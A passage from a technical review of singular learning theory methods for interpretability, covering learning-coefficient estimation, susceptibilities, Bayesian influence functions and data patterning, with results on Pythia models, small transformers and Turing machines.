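Estimating λ repeatedly can take more computation than training the network. In one experiment, Lau and colleagues trained a ResNet18 image classifier for 30,000 steps on batches of 512 images. Every 1,000 steps, they ran an SGLD chain of 3,000 steps on batches of 2,048. The 30 chains processed about twelve times as many images as the training did. The computation was modest in absolute terms, at 287 GPU-hours for 208 image experiments. For a large model, a developer would have to use fewer checkpoints, run shorter chains or study only part of the network.

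For networks with no known λ, Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates made under the same settings instead of relying on their absolute size. These comparisons can show that one checkpoint is more complex than another, but they can't predict when the posterior will switch between two solutions, because that depends on the size of the difference in λ. In the earlier example, the difference was 150 and the switch came at about 2.2 million training examples. With a difference of 300, it would come at about 4.6 million. The estimator also needs trained weights to start from, so it can't estimate λ for a rule that the network has not yet learned.

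### λ, flatness and Fisher information

Researchers measured the flatness of trained solutions long before they estimated λ. One approach is to approximate the loss near a solution as quadratic and calculate the logarithm of the product of its curvatures. If even one direction is flat, the product is zero and its logarithm is undefined. Lau and colleagues argue that this rules out the measure for neural networks, which have many flat directions.

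A second problem with flatness is that rescaling the weights into and out of a ReLU neuron changes the curvatures but not the function. λ stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates. Lau and colleagues rescaled two layers of a small network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, and their estimate of λ stayed constant. But they had to adjust the sampler by hand to match each rescaling, which would be impossible if the rescaling were unknown.

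Another flatness measure, more similar to the SGLD estimator, adds Gaussian noise to the weights and records the average rise in loss. For small noise, this rise is proportional to the sum of the curvatures. The SGLD estimator also records an average rise in loss, but its draws are supposed to follow the valley's real, non-Gaussian shape. If the pull towards w* is so strong that the loss hardly affects the draws, the estimator is just this flatness measure multiplied by a constant.

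The relation can be written exactly for a quadratic valley. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, use the Fisher information as their measure of curvature. Each eigenvalue μ of the Fisher matrix is the curvature in one direction, and the estimate is

λ̂ = ½ Σ sμ/(1 + sμ), with s = nβ/γ

With s = 10,000, a direction with μ = 0.01 contributes 0.495, close to the maximum of ½. One with μ = 0.0001 contributes 0.25, and one with μ = 0.000001 contributes only 0.005. When s is small, every term is approximately ½sμ, so the estimate is proportional to the Fisher trace, the sum of the eigenvalues. When s is large, the estimate approaches half the number of directions that are not flat.

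The sum and the count can give very different results. λ gives the number of things that the data determine, but doesn't measure how much each one matters. In an example by Ji and colleagues, a model with one parameter, θ, outputs kθ plus random noise. λ is ½ for every nonzero k, because the data always fix θ. But changing θ from 1 to 0 changes the output distribution by k²/2, which is 50 for k = 10 and 0.005 for k = 0.1.

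Showing that SLT provides information beyond curvature requires calculating an SLT estimate and curvature for the same network. Ji and colleagues report that earlier SLT estimates on large language models had not been distinguished from Fisher information in this way.

### Finding stages in training

So far, the estimator has mainly been used to divide training into stages. Ji and colleagues credit two studies with showing that changes in λ̂ during training mark stages of learning in small transformers (the architecture behind language models). The first is *Loss landscape degeneracy and stagewise development in transformers*, by Jesse Hoogland and colleagues. According to Lau and colleagues, Hoogland's group used the estimate to detect when language models develop in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the prompt. In the second study, Liam Carroll and colleagues looked at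 structure that forms and later disappears in small transformers that learn linear regression from examples in the prompt.

George Wang and colleagues restricted the estimate to the weights of one attention head at a time. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. Ji and colleagues write that this refined version separated heads with different roles in models whose mechanisms researchers already knew. In a study connecting λ with how far a model can be compressed, Einar Urdshals and colleagues applied the estimator to Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Ji and colleagues object that estimates on models of this size covered either whole models or components whose roles nobody had established independently, so there was nothing to check the estimates against.

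Many of these results describe the boundary between two stages as a phase transition. A sceptic can object that the evidence is often just an S-shaped curve, which ordinary gradient descent produces without any competition between solutions. Take a network with two weights, a and b, that multiplies its input by ab and should learn to multiply it by 1. With the loss ½(1 − ab)², equal small starting weights and very small steps, the product p = ab changes over time t as

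dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)

The solution is an S-shaped curve. If p starts at one millionth, it stays below 0.1 for the first 5.8 units of time and then climbs to 0.9 in the next 2.2. The loss stays almost level, drops steeply and levels off again. The drop is delayed because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, and both start very small. This is not a phase transition in SLT's sense, because the data never change and the posterior favours ab = 1 throughout.

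λ̂ can provide evidence beyond the loss curve if the two contain different information. Lau and colleagues recount that in the small network with polygon solutions, the loss fell in steps while λ̂ rose in steps, as one would expect if training moves from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones. However, the steps came at the same times in both curves, so the loss curve alone would have been enough to find the stages.

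The ResNet18 experiments give better evidence that λ̂ provides information beyond the training loss. Lau and colleagues varied the learning rate, the batch size and the momentum (how much of the previous step carries over into the next), with five random seeds for each setting. Most runs reached zero training loss, so they could not be ranked by loss. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum gave lower λ̂ and higher test accuracy. Lau and colleagues did not test whether a simple flatness measure would have ranked the same runs equally well, and they measured test accuracy only on images like those in the training set.

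λ̂ can also trace the loss curve upside down. The estimate is nβ times the difference between the average loss of the draws and the loss of the trained network. If the noise is strong enough to ruin the network, the draws have roughly the same high loss at every checkpoint, so λ̂ is roughly a constant minus nβ times the training loss.

Ji and colleagues found something close to this when they ran SGLD on all the weights of a one-billion-parameter language model. Across 154 checkpoints, the correlation between the estimate and the negative of the loss was 0.99. The match was weaker from step 2,000 onwards, where the assumption that the draws have a constant loss explained only 18 per cent of the variation on one version of their task and 49 per cent on another.

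Working out when a stage occurred in a completed training run is also much easier than predicting one. Researchers can recognise a plateau in λ̂ only after later checkpoints show where it ended. To test whether the estimate could serve as a warning, they would have to choose a threshold in advance and apply it while a model trains. They would then compare the results with those from testing the ability directly at every checkpoint, which usually takes less compute than estimating λ̂ with a chain of several thousand training steps.

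### A test against an independently identified circuit

Ji and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of λ̂ with what the parts of a language model do. They use mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Researchers in this field look for circuits, which are sets of components that together carry out a computation, and check them by intervening on the network. If SLT's measurements pick out real mechanisms, components that matter more to the computation should also have more tightly constrained weights.

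The model is Pythia-1B, which has one billion parameters and 154 public checkpoints. It has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP, a block of ordinary neurons), for a total of 144 components. The task is to close nested brackets. After "( [ ]", for example, the next closing bracket must be ")". A simple algorithm that keeps a stack of the open brackets gives the correct answer, so the researchers know every intermediate value exactly.

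The trained model predicts the correct closing bracket at 59.5 per cent of the scored positions. Most of its errors are predictions of an opening bracket, which is usually also legal at that point. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranks the correct one first 86 per cent of the time.

Ji and colleagues found the circuit without using any geometry. They ablated each component in turn, removing its output, and measured how much worse the model became at telling the right closing bracket from a wrong one. They then used further interventions to assign roles to 26 components. Early components encode the brackets and update the stack, later ones read off the required bracket type, and the last ones produce the answer.

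They then tested the circuit on new strings. When they deleted the 24 dimensions that encode the stack from the components that write it, accuracy fell from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent. Deleting the same number of random dimensions left accuracy between 58.4 and 62.6 per cent. This is strong evidence that the model uses the stack information.

### Where standard sampling went wrong

Before comparing the circuit with geometry, Ji and colleagues checked how far SGLD moves the weights. They defined a region in which the model still makes nearly the same predictions. Within this region, among other limits, accuracy changes by at most two percentage points and no block of weights moves by more than half its typical size.

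None of the chains with ordinary settings stayed inside. The paper's own sweep over all components ran SGLD for 160 steps with η = 0.000025 on each attention head. Over that many steps, the noise alone moves each weight by about √(160 × 0.000025) = 0.063. In a sample of 24 cases, covering five components and the full model at four checkpoints, the median chain moved weights by 4.8 times their typical size. For the full model at the last checkpoint, the loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 to 10.56. Guessing uniformly among all 50,304 tokens would give 10.83, so the sampler was measuring a network that predicted closing brackets barely better than chance.

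The settings recommended by the standard software package did not solve the problem. They moved the weights by 3.0 or 6.9 times their typical size, depending on the step size. With the smaller step, most chains drifted to weights that fitted the bracket data better than the trained model did, and the median estimate was −172. A pull strong enough to keep the chain inside the region (γ around 700,000) made the loss gradient negligible by comparison.

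Some of this is specific to the bracket task. Pythia learned to predict general text, so its weights are not at a minimum of the loss on closing brackets, and Lau and colleagues had already warned that this leads to negative estimates. Sampling with the model's ordinary training loss avoids that problem, but the weights still move away from their starting point, mostly because of the noise and by an amount that depends on the step size and the length of the chain. The close match in deep linear networks does not guarantee that a chain stays local in a language model, so anyone who reports λ̂ for a large model should also report how far the weights moved and how its predictions changed.

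### How well geometry matched the circuit

Ji and colleagues replaced SGLD with draws explicitly confined to the safe region. To make each checkpoint an exact minimum, they measured how far the changed model's predictions departed from the checkpoint's own, rather than measuring the loss on the correct answers. They changed each of the 144 components separately at each of the 154 checkpoints, and also calculated the Fisher information for all 22,176 combinations.

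Inside the region, curvature predicted the loss almost exactly. When the weights moved by 2.5 per cent of their typical size, the average loss differed from the quadratic prediction by 0.04 per cent. At the final checkpoint, the sampled estimate of λ ranked the components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did, with a rank correlation of 0.997, so a plain measure of curvature would have worked as well for this model and task.

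The calculation also failed to produce a definite λ. As s increases, the estimate should level off once it includes every constrained direction. Instead it grew about fourfold with each tenfold increase in s, and faster at the largest values, because the network's directions range from steep to flat without a gap. An estimate of λ for such a component means little without the temperature and localisation strength used to compute it. Vaintrob raised this problem of nearly flat directions as an objection to SLT, and here it occurs in a real language model.

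At the final checkpoint, ablating components with higher estimates tended to have a larger effect. The rank correlation between estimate and effect was 0.64 over all components, 0.80 among the MLPs and 0.51 among the attention heads. On brackets in natural text, where nobody had identified the circuit and there were only 177 positions to score, the correlation was 0.16.

The result also depends on the units. The main experiment measured each movement relative to the typical size of the weights. When Ji and colleagues used equal absolute movements instead, which also changed the size of the disturbance, the correlations rose to 0.86 on the artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text. In theory λ doesn't depend on such choices, but estimates at a finite temperature do.

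Ji and colleagues tested whether geometry and function change together by comparing the change in each component's geometry between neighbouring checkpoints with the change in its ablation effect. After they controlled for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step, the median rank correlation for the Fisher trace was 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 97 per cent of components. A second set of bracket strings gave almost the same result.

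Most of this agreement did not concern individual components. Ji and colleagues also compared each component's geometry with the median ablation effect over the whole model, and with the effect of another component chosen at random:

| Measurement of a component | Correlation with its own ablation effect | With the median effect in the model | With a random other component's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
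| Fisher trace (sum of curvatures) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Count of constrained directions (s = 10⁶) | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Curvature when scaling the component's output | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The Fisher trace followed the median effect almost as well as it followed the component's own effect, so it mainly reflects change across the whole model. It also barely distinguished the circuit from the rest of the network, with a correlation of 0.56 for the 26 circuit components and 0.49 for the other 118.

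The count of constrained directions is the quantity closest to what λ is supposed to measure, and it was much more specific to its component. But it worked mainly for components outside the circuit, where the correlation was 0.47, compared with only 0.09 inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component grows in importance by acting more strongly along directions that the data already constrain, which does not change the count. Similarly, in the example of the output kθ, λ stays at ½ however large k becomes.

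The result in the last row of the table is less impressive than it looks, because the measurement is closely related to what it predicts. It records how scaling a component's output up or down by a fraction of a per cent changes the predictions, and an ablation scales the same output down to zero. The measurement could still serve as a less disruptive substitute for ablation. Calculating it requires neither SLT nor an estimate of λ.

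A component's curvature can also change because of other parts of the network. For 33 components, Ji and colleagues built hybrid models that combined weights from different checkpoints. The component's own weights accounted for only 21 per cent of the change in its Fisher trace. Earlier parts of the network, which supply its input, accounted for 35 per cent, and the rest of the network, mostly later layers, for 44 per cent. An alarm on one attention head could therefore go off because of changes elsewhere.

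A monitor that measures components one at a time could also miss a function that several interchangeable components share. The eight attention heads in the first layer share a role, so removing one does little harm but removing all eight does a great deal. The sum of their Fisher traces correlated with the sum of the effects of removing each head alone (0.71), but hardly at all with the effect of removing all eight together (0.03). Measurements on pairs of components predicted their interactions only weakly, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.16, compared with 0.05 for control pairs.

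These correlations don't test for early warning, because they compare changes over the same interval. The public checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart after step 512, so a warning that came fewer steps ahead would not show up. The study does follow one quantity that the model clearly learns, the distance back to the most recent unmatched bracket. A simple linear readout of the model's internal state explained 3 per cent of the variation in this distance at the start of training and 68 per cent by the end. No measurement from inside the safe region tracked this improvement. The SGLD estimate that left the region followed its overall course, with a correlation of 0.46, but the correlation for changes between neighbouring checkpoints was only 0.02.

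## Tracing behaviour back to training data

A learning coefficient summarises a whole network or component in one number. Ji and colleagues point out that a change in this number doesn't show which computation has changed. It also doesn't show which training examples caused the change. A developer whose reward model favours long answers, for example, needs to know which comparisons in the training data are responsible. A susceptibility estimates how a property of the model would change if one training example were given slightly more weight. Researchers calculate it from the same kind of randomly shifted networks that they use to estimate the learning coefficient.

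### Why the derivative is a covariance

An observable is any function φ of the parameters, such as the loss on a benchmark. Write ⟨φ⟩ for its average over the posterior. Now move a small share h of the total training weight from the dataset as a whole onto one example. The susceptibility is the rate at which ⟨φ⟩ responds, divided by nβ to fix the scale:

χ = (1/nβ) × d⟨φ⟩/dh, taken at h = 0

*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea from physics, where magnetic susceptibility measures how a material's magnetisation responds to a small external field. Applying the definition directly would require a new posterior for every training example. A standard result from physics avoids this by showing that the response depends only on how φ varies within the original posterior.

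Let ℓ be the example's loss and L the average training loss. After the shift, the training loss is L + h(ℓ − L), so the posterior probability of each parameter setting is multiplied by e^(−nβh(ℓ−L)). For small h, this factor is about 1 − nβh(ℓ − L). Settings that do worse on the example than on the data as a whole lose probability, and settings that do better gain it. Averaging φ with the new probabilities gives approximately

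⟨φ⟩ − nβh × [⟨φ(ℓ − L)⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ℓ − L⟩]

The square bracket is the covariance of φ and ℓ − L, which is positive when both tend to be high in the same settings. Therefore

χ = −Cov[φ, ℓ − L]

Suppose φ is a reward model's loss on test comparisons where the correct answer is the shorter one, and we have four draws from the posterior:

| Draw | φ | ℓ − L | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
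| 2 | 2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Average | 2.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The covariance is 0.25 − 2.5 × 0 = 0.25, so χ = −0.25. Giving this training example more weight would lower φ and so make the model better at recognising short correct answers. Giving more weight to an example with a positive χ would make the model worse at this.

The formula is accurate only for small changes. With nβ = 30, the value Baker and colleagues used, moving 1/300 of the training weight onto the example lowers the average of φ from 2.5 to 2.475, which matches the formula's prediction to three decimal places. If we move a third of the weight, the formula predicts an average of 0, but the exact average, calculated by reweighting the four draws, is 1.16.

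### One set of draws for every example

The draws come from the posterior for the original data, so they don't depend on which example we want to study. At each draw, researchers compute the loss on every training example and the value of every observable. The covariance between an example's loss and an observable's value across the draws gives the susceptibility for that pair. With 500 draws, 10,000 training comparisons and three observables, this yields 30,000 susceptibilities from five million loss evaluations on the training comparisons, without retraining the model. Measuring the same effects by leaving out one comparison at a time would take 10,000 training runs.

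The susceptibility to a collection of text is the average of the susceptibilities to its examples. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) credit Gordon and colleagues with establishing this for sequence models. Baker and colleagues checked it by comparing averages over single tokens with separate measurements on collections. The correlation was 0.96, and the fitted line had a slope of 9.8, close to the 10 their set-up implied.

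Correlations estimated from the shared draws are somewhat noisy. Two unrelated lists of 100 independent draws typically have a correlation of around 0.1 in size, so among 10,000 irrelevant examples, several hundred would have a correlation beyond 0.2 in either direction. Successive SGLD draws resemble one another, which reduces the effective number of draws and increases the noise. A long list of "most influential" examples can therefore contain many that have no influence.

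### Classical influence functions

Statisticians have estimated the effect of single data points since the 1970s with influence functions, which assume that training ends at the bottom of a valley. At that point the slope of the total training loss is zero. Extra weight on example i adds a slope of ∇ℓᵢ, and the minimum moves until the slopes cancel again. If H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, the parameters move by −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ for each unit of extra weight. Multiplying by the slope of φ gives the change in the observable:

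influence = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

Dividing by curvature makes the influence very large when the valley is nearly flat. Suppose a model has one parameter, φ has slope 2 and ℓᵢ has slope 0.5. With a curvature of 10, the influence is −0.1. With a curvature of 0.001, it is −1,000, and with zero curvature it is undefined. Neural networks have many flat directions, so their Hessians have no inverse.

The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant γ to the curvature in every direction. At a curvature of 0.001, the influence shrinks to about −1 with γ = 1, but only to about −10 with γ = 0.1. In flat directions, the result therefore depends almost entirely on the researcher's choice of γ.

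The other obstacle is the size of the Hessian, which has 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters. EK-FAC, one of the most accurate methods in use at scale, approximates the matrix one layer at a time and builds each layer's block from two much smaller matrices. The approximation has an error that more data can't remove, and it works only for some types of layer.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the inverse Hessian with a covariance over networks sampled around the trained one. The observable is usually the loss on a query, an example whose prediction the researcher wants to explain. The influence of training example i on query j is then the negative covariance of their losses, −Cov[ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ]. This works for any differentiable network and at any checkpoint, even one that is not at a minimum.

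Kreer and colleagues expand the Bayesian version's covariance as a series and show that its leading term is the damped classical formula, with the localisation strength γ as the damping constant. The Bayesian version therefore avoids the inversion but still requires choosing γ. It also includes higher-order terms, which depend on more than the slopes of the two losses.

Those terms are essential for the observable that Baker and colleagues use, the rise in loss when only one attention head's weights change. At a minimum of the loss, this observable has zero slope, so the classical formula gives every training example an influence of zero. The covariance also depends on the curvature of each example's loss, so it can still distinguish between examples.

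### Tests against retraining

Researchers can test a method of this kind by changing the training data, retraining the network and comparing the result with the method's prediction. Kreer and colleagues did this with an image classifier of about two million parameters, trained on the CIFAR-10 collection of small photographs. They retrained it 100 times on random subsets of the images and, for each subset, added up its images' influence scores to predict the retrained network's losses on 10,000 test images. They scored each method by the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses.

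The Bayesian method performed about as well as EK-FAC, scoring slightly higher when the dataset was small and slightly lower when it was large, though the second difference was within the margin of error. Both methods consistently beat two others that require less computation. But when Kreer and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with five random seeds, the scores varied substantially from seed to seed, and the different methods' scores rose and fell together. The researchers conclude that either this score is an unreliable measure or influence functions in general fail to capture the effects of individual training examples.

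The Bayesian method did worse on language. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, on random halves of 4,096 passages from Wikipedia, again 100 times:

| Method | How it estimates influence | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | Slopes and an approximate inverse Hessian | 0.221 |
| GradSim | Product of the two slopes, ignoring curvature | 0.198 |
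| Bayesian influence function | Covariance over posterior draws | 0.110 |

The standard deviations were 0.11 to 0.13, about as large as the gap between the best and worst scores. The 0.110 was the best result from a wide search over sampler settings, and a developer without retrained models for comparison could not choose settings this way. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to immature sampling methods for language models and expect better samplers to close it. On this evidence, a developer deciding which passages to remove would do better with the simple product of slopes.

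The Bayesian method has a clearer advantage in speed on large models. EK-FAC has to fit its approximation before it can score anything, while each draw adds to the Bayesian method's running time. EK-FAC was about five times faster on the small image classifier. On the largest Pythia models tested, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster at tracing 18 queries to 400 training passages. This advantage would shrink with more queries, because EK-FAC can reuse its fit. Retraining models of this size to check accuracy would have taken too much compute, so the comparison measured only speed.

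The Bayesian method can also trace the influence of each token on every other token. In Pythia-2.8B, it linked "She" with the French "elle", and "3" with "three". These matches are plausible, but a method that only detected similar meanings would find them too.

The two methods sometimes disagree about whether a training example helps or harms. For a photograph of a lemon, the Bayesian scores implied that training on oranges lowers the loss, while EK-FAC implied that it raises it. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both could be right, because oranges may help a network recognise fruit in general but make it harder to tell one fruit from another. They have not tested this explanation. A developer deciding whether to remove the oranges would need to know which effect is larger after retraining.

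### The induction circuit

Baker and colleagues used susceptibilities to look for structure inside a language model with three million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each. For each head, the observable was the rise in loss when only that head's weights moved. They measured the observable's susceptibility to 20,000 tokens from each of more than a dozen collections of text, including computer code, patents and emails.

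After the researchers subtract each head's average, a negative susceptibility means that shifts in the head's weights which raise the overall loss also tend to make the token less probable. They would expect this if the head helps to predict the token. A positive value suggests that the head suppresses it. The sign can differ for the same token within one head. For example, "to" had positive values in the ordinary English of scientific papers and negative values where it was part of a typesetting command.

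The results form a large table with a row for each token and a column for each head. Baker and colleagues analysed it with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of columns that account for the most variation. All the heads contributed nearly equally to the first component, which accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the first layer and 99 per cent in the second. Word endings were at one extreme of this component and word beginnings and spaces at the other, so the researchers interpreted it as a sign that the model had learned to divide text into words.

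Some of this uniformity may come from the estimator. Baker and colleagues average φ over draws in which only one head's weights vary, but they average ℓ − L over draws in which the whole network's weights vary. The product of these two averages has the same pattern across tokens for every head and differs only in scale, so it could contribute to a shared first component regardless of what the heads do.

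The important component is the second, which separated the heads of the induction circuit from all the others. An induction circuit continues repeated sequences. If a rare name such as "Vorn Adley" appeared earlier in the text, the circuit predicts "Adley" when "Vorn" comes up again. George Wang and colleagues had already identified five of these heads, partly by removing heads and measuring the damage. All five had positive values in the second component, and the other eleven heads had negative values. The tokens at one end of the component were mostly from repeated sequences of this kind. If the signs had been random, a layer of eight heads would show the known division only about once in 128 tries. The result also held in four separately trained networks.

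The match is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence, and the researchers could check it against the earlier, independent list of heads. But they did not say in advance which component would match the circuit. The second component accounted for only 1.8 per cent of the variation in the first layer and 0.4 per cent in the second. Without such a list, someone studying an unfamiliar network would have had little reason to single it out. Baker and colleagues interpreted the word-boundary component after seeing it. They also linked a third component to matching brackets, because three of the five heads with positive values had that role in the earlier study, but they describe this match as less clear.

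A later, stronger test changed the weight of the tokens at the second component's extremes. If the component concerns the induction circuit, this should change when the circuit forms. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) reports that the reweighting sped up or delayed the circuit's formation, as predicted.

The token susceptibilities were almost uncorrelated with how much each prediction worsened when the researchers removed a head. Baker and colleagues take this as evidence that the method adds new information. It could also mean that many of the individual values are noise and that a pattern appears only after combining thousands of tokens. In that case, the method could describe a circuit's general role but could not reliably explain a single prediction.

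The measurements are expensive because every head needs its own set of draws. The token-level results took 16 GPUs 50 hours each, about 200 GPU-hours for each of the four small networks. Baker and colleagues put the cost of measuring one checkpoint at about $2,000 for a model with 410 million parameters and $5,000 for one with 1.4 billion. A company that trains large models could afford this. Baker and colleagues are less sure that the analysis will scale, and they don't expect principal components alone to find interesting structure in larger models.

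### Maps of a developing model

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares separately trained networks using UMAP, an algorithm that places points with many coordinates on a flat map so that similar points stay close together. Four training runs used different heads for tasks such as induction, but the overall structure was very similar in all four. This suggests that the data and architecture determine the general layout, while chance determines which head does what. If this held for larger models, it would be useful for a tool, since a developer could look for the same structure in each new run without knowing which heads contain it.

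Looking at the maps, the researchers also noticed a part that they named the spacing fin, which they suggest as a target for later work on mechanisms. They acknowledge that relying on UMAP is a limitation, and it remains open whether the same layout appears with other model sizes and other ways of dividing text into tokens. Wang and Murfet have since changed the training data to stunt the fin, and to grow a similar one for delimiters such as brackets. This shows that the training data affect the fin predictably, but it doesn't show what the fin does for the model.

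### Programs whose structure is known

Researchers can rarely be certain of a language model's true internal structure. Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, avoid this problem by studying programs that they can read in full. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer. It reads one symbol at a time, and a table of rules determines what it writes, which internal state it enters and which way it moves. Snikkers and colleagues replace each fixed entry in the table with a probability distribution, so a program becomes a point in a continuous space, surrounded by slightly unreliable versions of itself. The loss is the average squared probability of failing to reach the right verdict.

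In the main task, a machine reads a string made of either the letters A and B or the digits 0 and 1, and must accept it if it contains an A or a 0. Snikkers and colleagues examined 38,019 simple machines that classify every test string correctly. All of them have zero loss, so training loss and test error can't distinguish between them, just as they couldn't distinguish the length rule from the correctness rule.

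The machines reach the verdict in different ways. Some keep two separate routes, with one intermediate state that only accepted inputs visit and another that only rejected inputs visit. Others use the same states for both. Snikkers and colleagues proved that separate routes affect the structure of the table of susceptibilities, which has a row for each input and a column for each of the machine's rules. The part of the table with rows for accepted inputs and columns for the rejecting route's rules has a rank of at most two, so each of its rows is a weighted sum of the same two patterns. The same is true of the part for rejected inputs and the accepting route's rules.

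This result was a prediction in the strict sense, because it follows from a proof, and the estimated susceptibilities agreed with it. Diagnosis also requires the reverse to hold, since a developer would start with the susceptibilities and infer the program from them. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, but in the experiment a machine had separate routes exactly when its table contained a suitable pair of low-rank blocks.

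A second theorem concerns symmetry. Swapping A with 0 and B with 1 throughout leaves the task unchanged. It also leaves some of the machines unchanged, in some cases once their two intermediate states are exchanged as well. The theorem is that the susceptibility table for these machines stays the same when its rows and columns are rearranged to match. Snikkers and colleagues also constructed a minimal example in which susceptibilities detect structure that the Hessian misses, which supports the claim that the higher-order terms can matter.

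The study is the clearest evidence that susceptibilities can show how a program works when its behaviour on the test inputs cannot. However, the programs are tiny, and each starts at exactly zero loss, which a language model never reaches. Programs can also differ in structure without differing in behaviour. Two of Snikkers and colleagues' example machines, one with separate routes and one without, solve the task correctly, so a developer who could tell them apart would still have no reason to prefer either.

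### Can the local posterior reveal structure?

These studies all rely on a hypothesis that Daniel Murfet and Will Troiani named structural Bayesianism. It holds that the posterior around a trained network encodes the network's internal structure. The reasoning is that each mechanism constrains the weights in its own way, so some changes to the weights have no effect, others can compensate for one another, and others ruin particular predictions. Measuring enough observables should then reveal the mechanisms.

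The Turing-machine theorems prove particular cases of this, and the induction circuit in a small language model is good evidence for it. The evidence is weaker for larger models. In their bracket-circuit test, Ji and colleagues measured the geometry of the loss, not susceptibilities. Standard sampling settings also moved each weight by several times its size and changed the model's predictions, so a covariance over those samples would describe the altered networks rather than the trained one. Most of the positive results come from researchers at Timaeus and Resolution and their collaborators, so independent replication would strengthen the evidence considerably.

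Even if the hypothesis is right, a posterior based on the training loss can't constrain weights that matter only for a kind of input missing from the training data. Changing them doesn't change the training loss, so random draws from the posterior will scramble whatever those weights compute. Observables based on the training loss, like those of Baker and colleagues, can't detect that computation. An observable measured on the missing inputs could, but to choose it a developer would already have to suspect which inputs matter.

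## Choosing training data to produce a wanted behaviour

A table of susceptibilities predicts how a model will change when a developer reweights its training data. In patterning, the developer uses the table in reverse, specifying a change in the model and calculating the reweighting that should produce it. Wang and Murfet introduced the method on small models in January 2026. In September, Wang and colleagues applied it to a reward model with nine billion parameters to reduce its preference for long and heavily formatted answers.

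### From a wanted change to a set of weights

The developer first chooses some observables, such as a reward model's losses on several sets of test comparisons, and writes the wanted changes in their posterior averages as a list, dμ. A second list, dh, holds the change in weight of each training example. For small changes, and leaving out a constant factor, the susceptibility table χ connects the two:

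dμ = χ dh

The table has a row for each observable and a column for each training example. With three observables and 70,000 examples, a great many reweightings have the same predicted effect. The Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, written χ⁺, picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weight changes:

dh = χ⁺ dμ

Suppose there is one observable, a test loss, and three training examples with susceptibilities of −0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. To lower the loss by 0.14, the formula raises the weight of the first example by 0.3 and lowers the other two by 0.1 and 0.2. The predicted change is (−0.3 × 0.3) + (0.1 × −0.1) + (0.2 × −0.2) = −0.14. Moving 0.28 of weight from the third example to the first would give the same predicted change, but the squared weight changes would add up to 0.157 instead of 0.14. The formula therefore spreads small changes over many examples.

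With several observables, some changes need much larger reweightings than others. χ splits into modes, each of which pairs a pattern of reweighting with the pattern of change it produces in the observables. A mode's strength σ is the size of the change produced by a reweighting of size 1. Suppose one mode lowers a reward model's losses on short and long correct answers together, with σ = 1, and another lowers one loss while raising the other, with σ = 0.1. A change of size 0.2 then takes a reweighting of size 0.2 in the first mode and of size 2 in the second.

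The pseudo-inverse divides by the coupling strength σ, so it amplifies the weakly coupled directions, along with any errors in them. If the true strength is 0.05 and the estimate is 0.1, the developer gets only half the intended change. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that even a good estimate of χ can have a pseudo-inverse far from that of the true χ. Ridge regularisation, a standard correction, limits the amplification, but they did not test it.

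Reweighting the training examples cannot produce every change. If every example moves the two losses by the same amount in the same direction, no reweighting can make the losses change differently. The pseudo-inverse gives the closest change that the data can produce, which in this case is no change, so the developer would need new examples.

### Speeding up and delaying a circuit

Wang and Murfet first tried the method on the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, in the same small language model that Baker and colleagues had studied. They targeted a single mode, the component that separates the circuit's attention heads from the other heads. For such a target, the formula reduces to reweighting the tokens at one end of the component. They multiplied the loss on those tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models at each setting.

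The circuit almost completely failed to form at 0, and formed earlier than usual at 2 and 4. The unmodified models typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained at 4 often had three. Every altered setting also raised the loss on ordinary text.

These results match the prediction, but they are a weak test of the theory. The reweighted tokens come mostly from repeated sequences, so anyone would expect a model to learn less about repetition when those tokens no longer count. A simple search for repeated word pairs would probably have found many of the same tokens, but Wang and Murfet did not compare the two methods. Measuring the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

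### Choosing between two bracket rules

The next experiment is more informative because no training example favours either behaviour. It uses a task from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), in which a small transformer decides whether a sequence of up to 40 brackets is valid. Two rules fit the training data. The nesting rule requires every closing bracket to match an earlier opening one, while the counting rule only requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The sequence "())(" passes the count but isn't nested. The training data contain no sequences of this kind, so both rules classify every training example correctly. The excluded sequences then test which rule a model has learned, because it will classify all of them correctly if it checks nesting and none of them correctly if it counts.

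Li and colleagues found that models with certain attention heads usually follow the nesting rule. But some types of these heads work against the rule, so their presence can help predict whether a model follows it without explaining how the model works.

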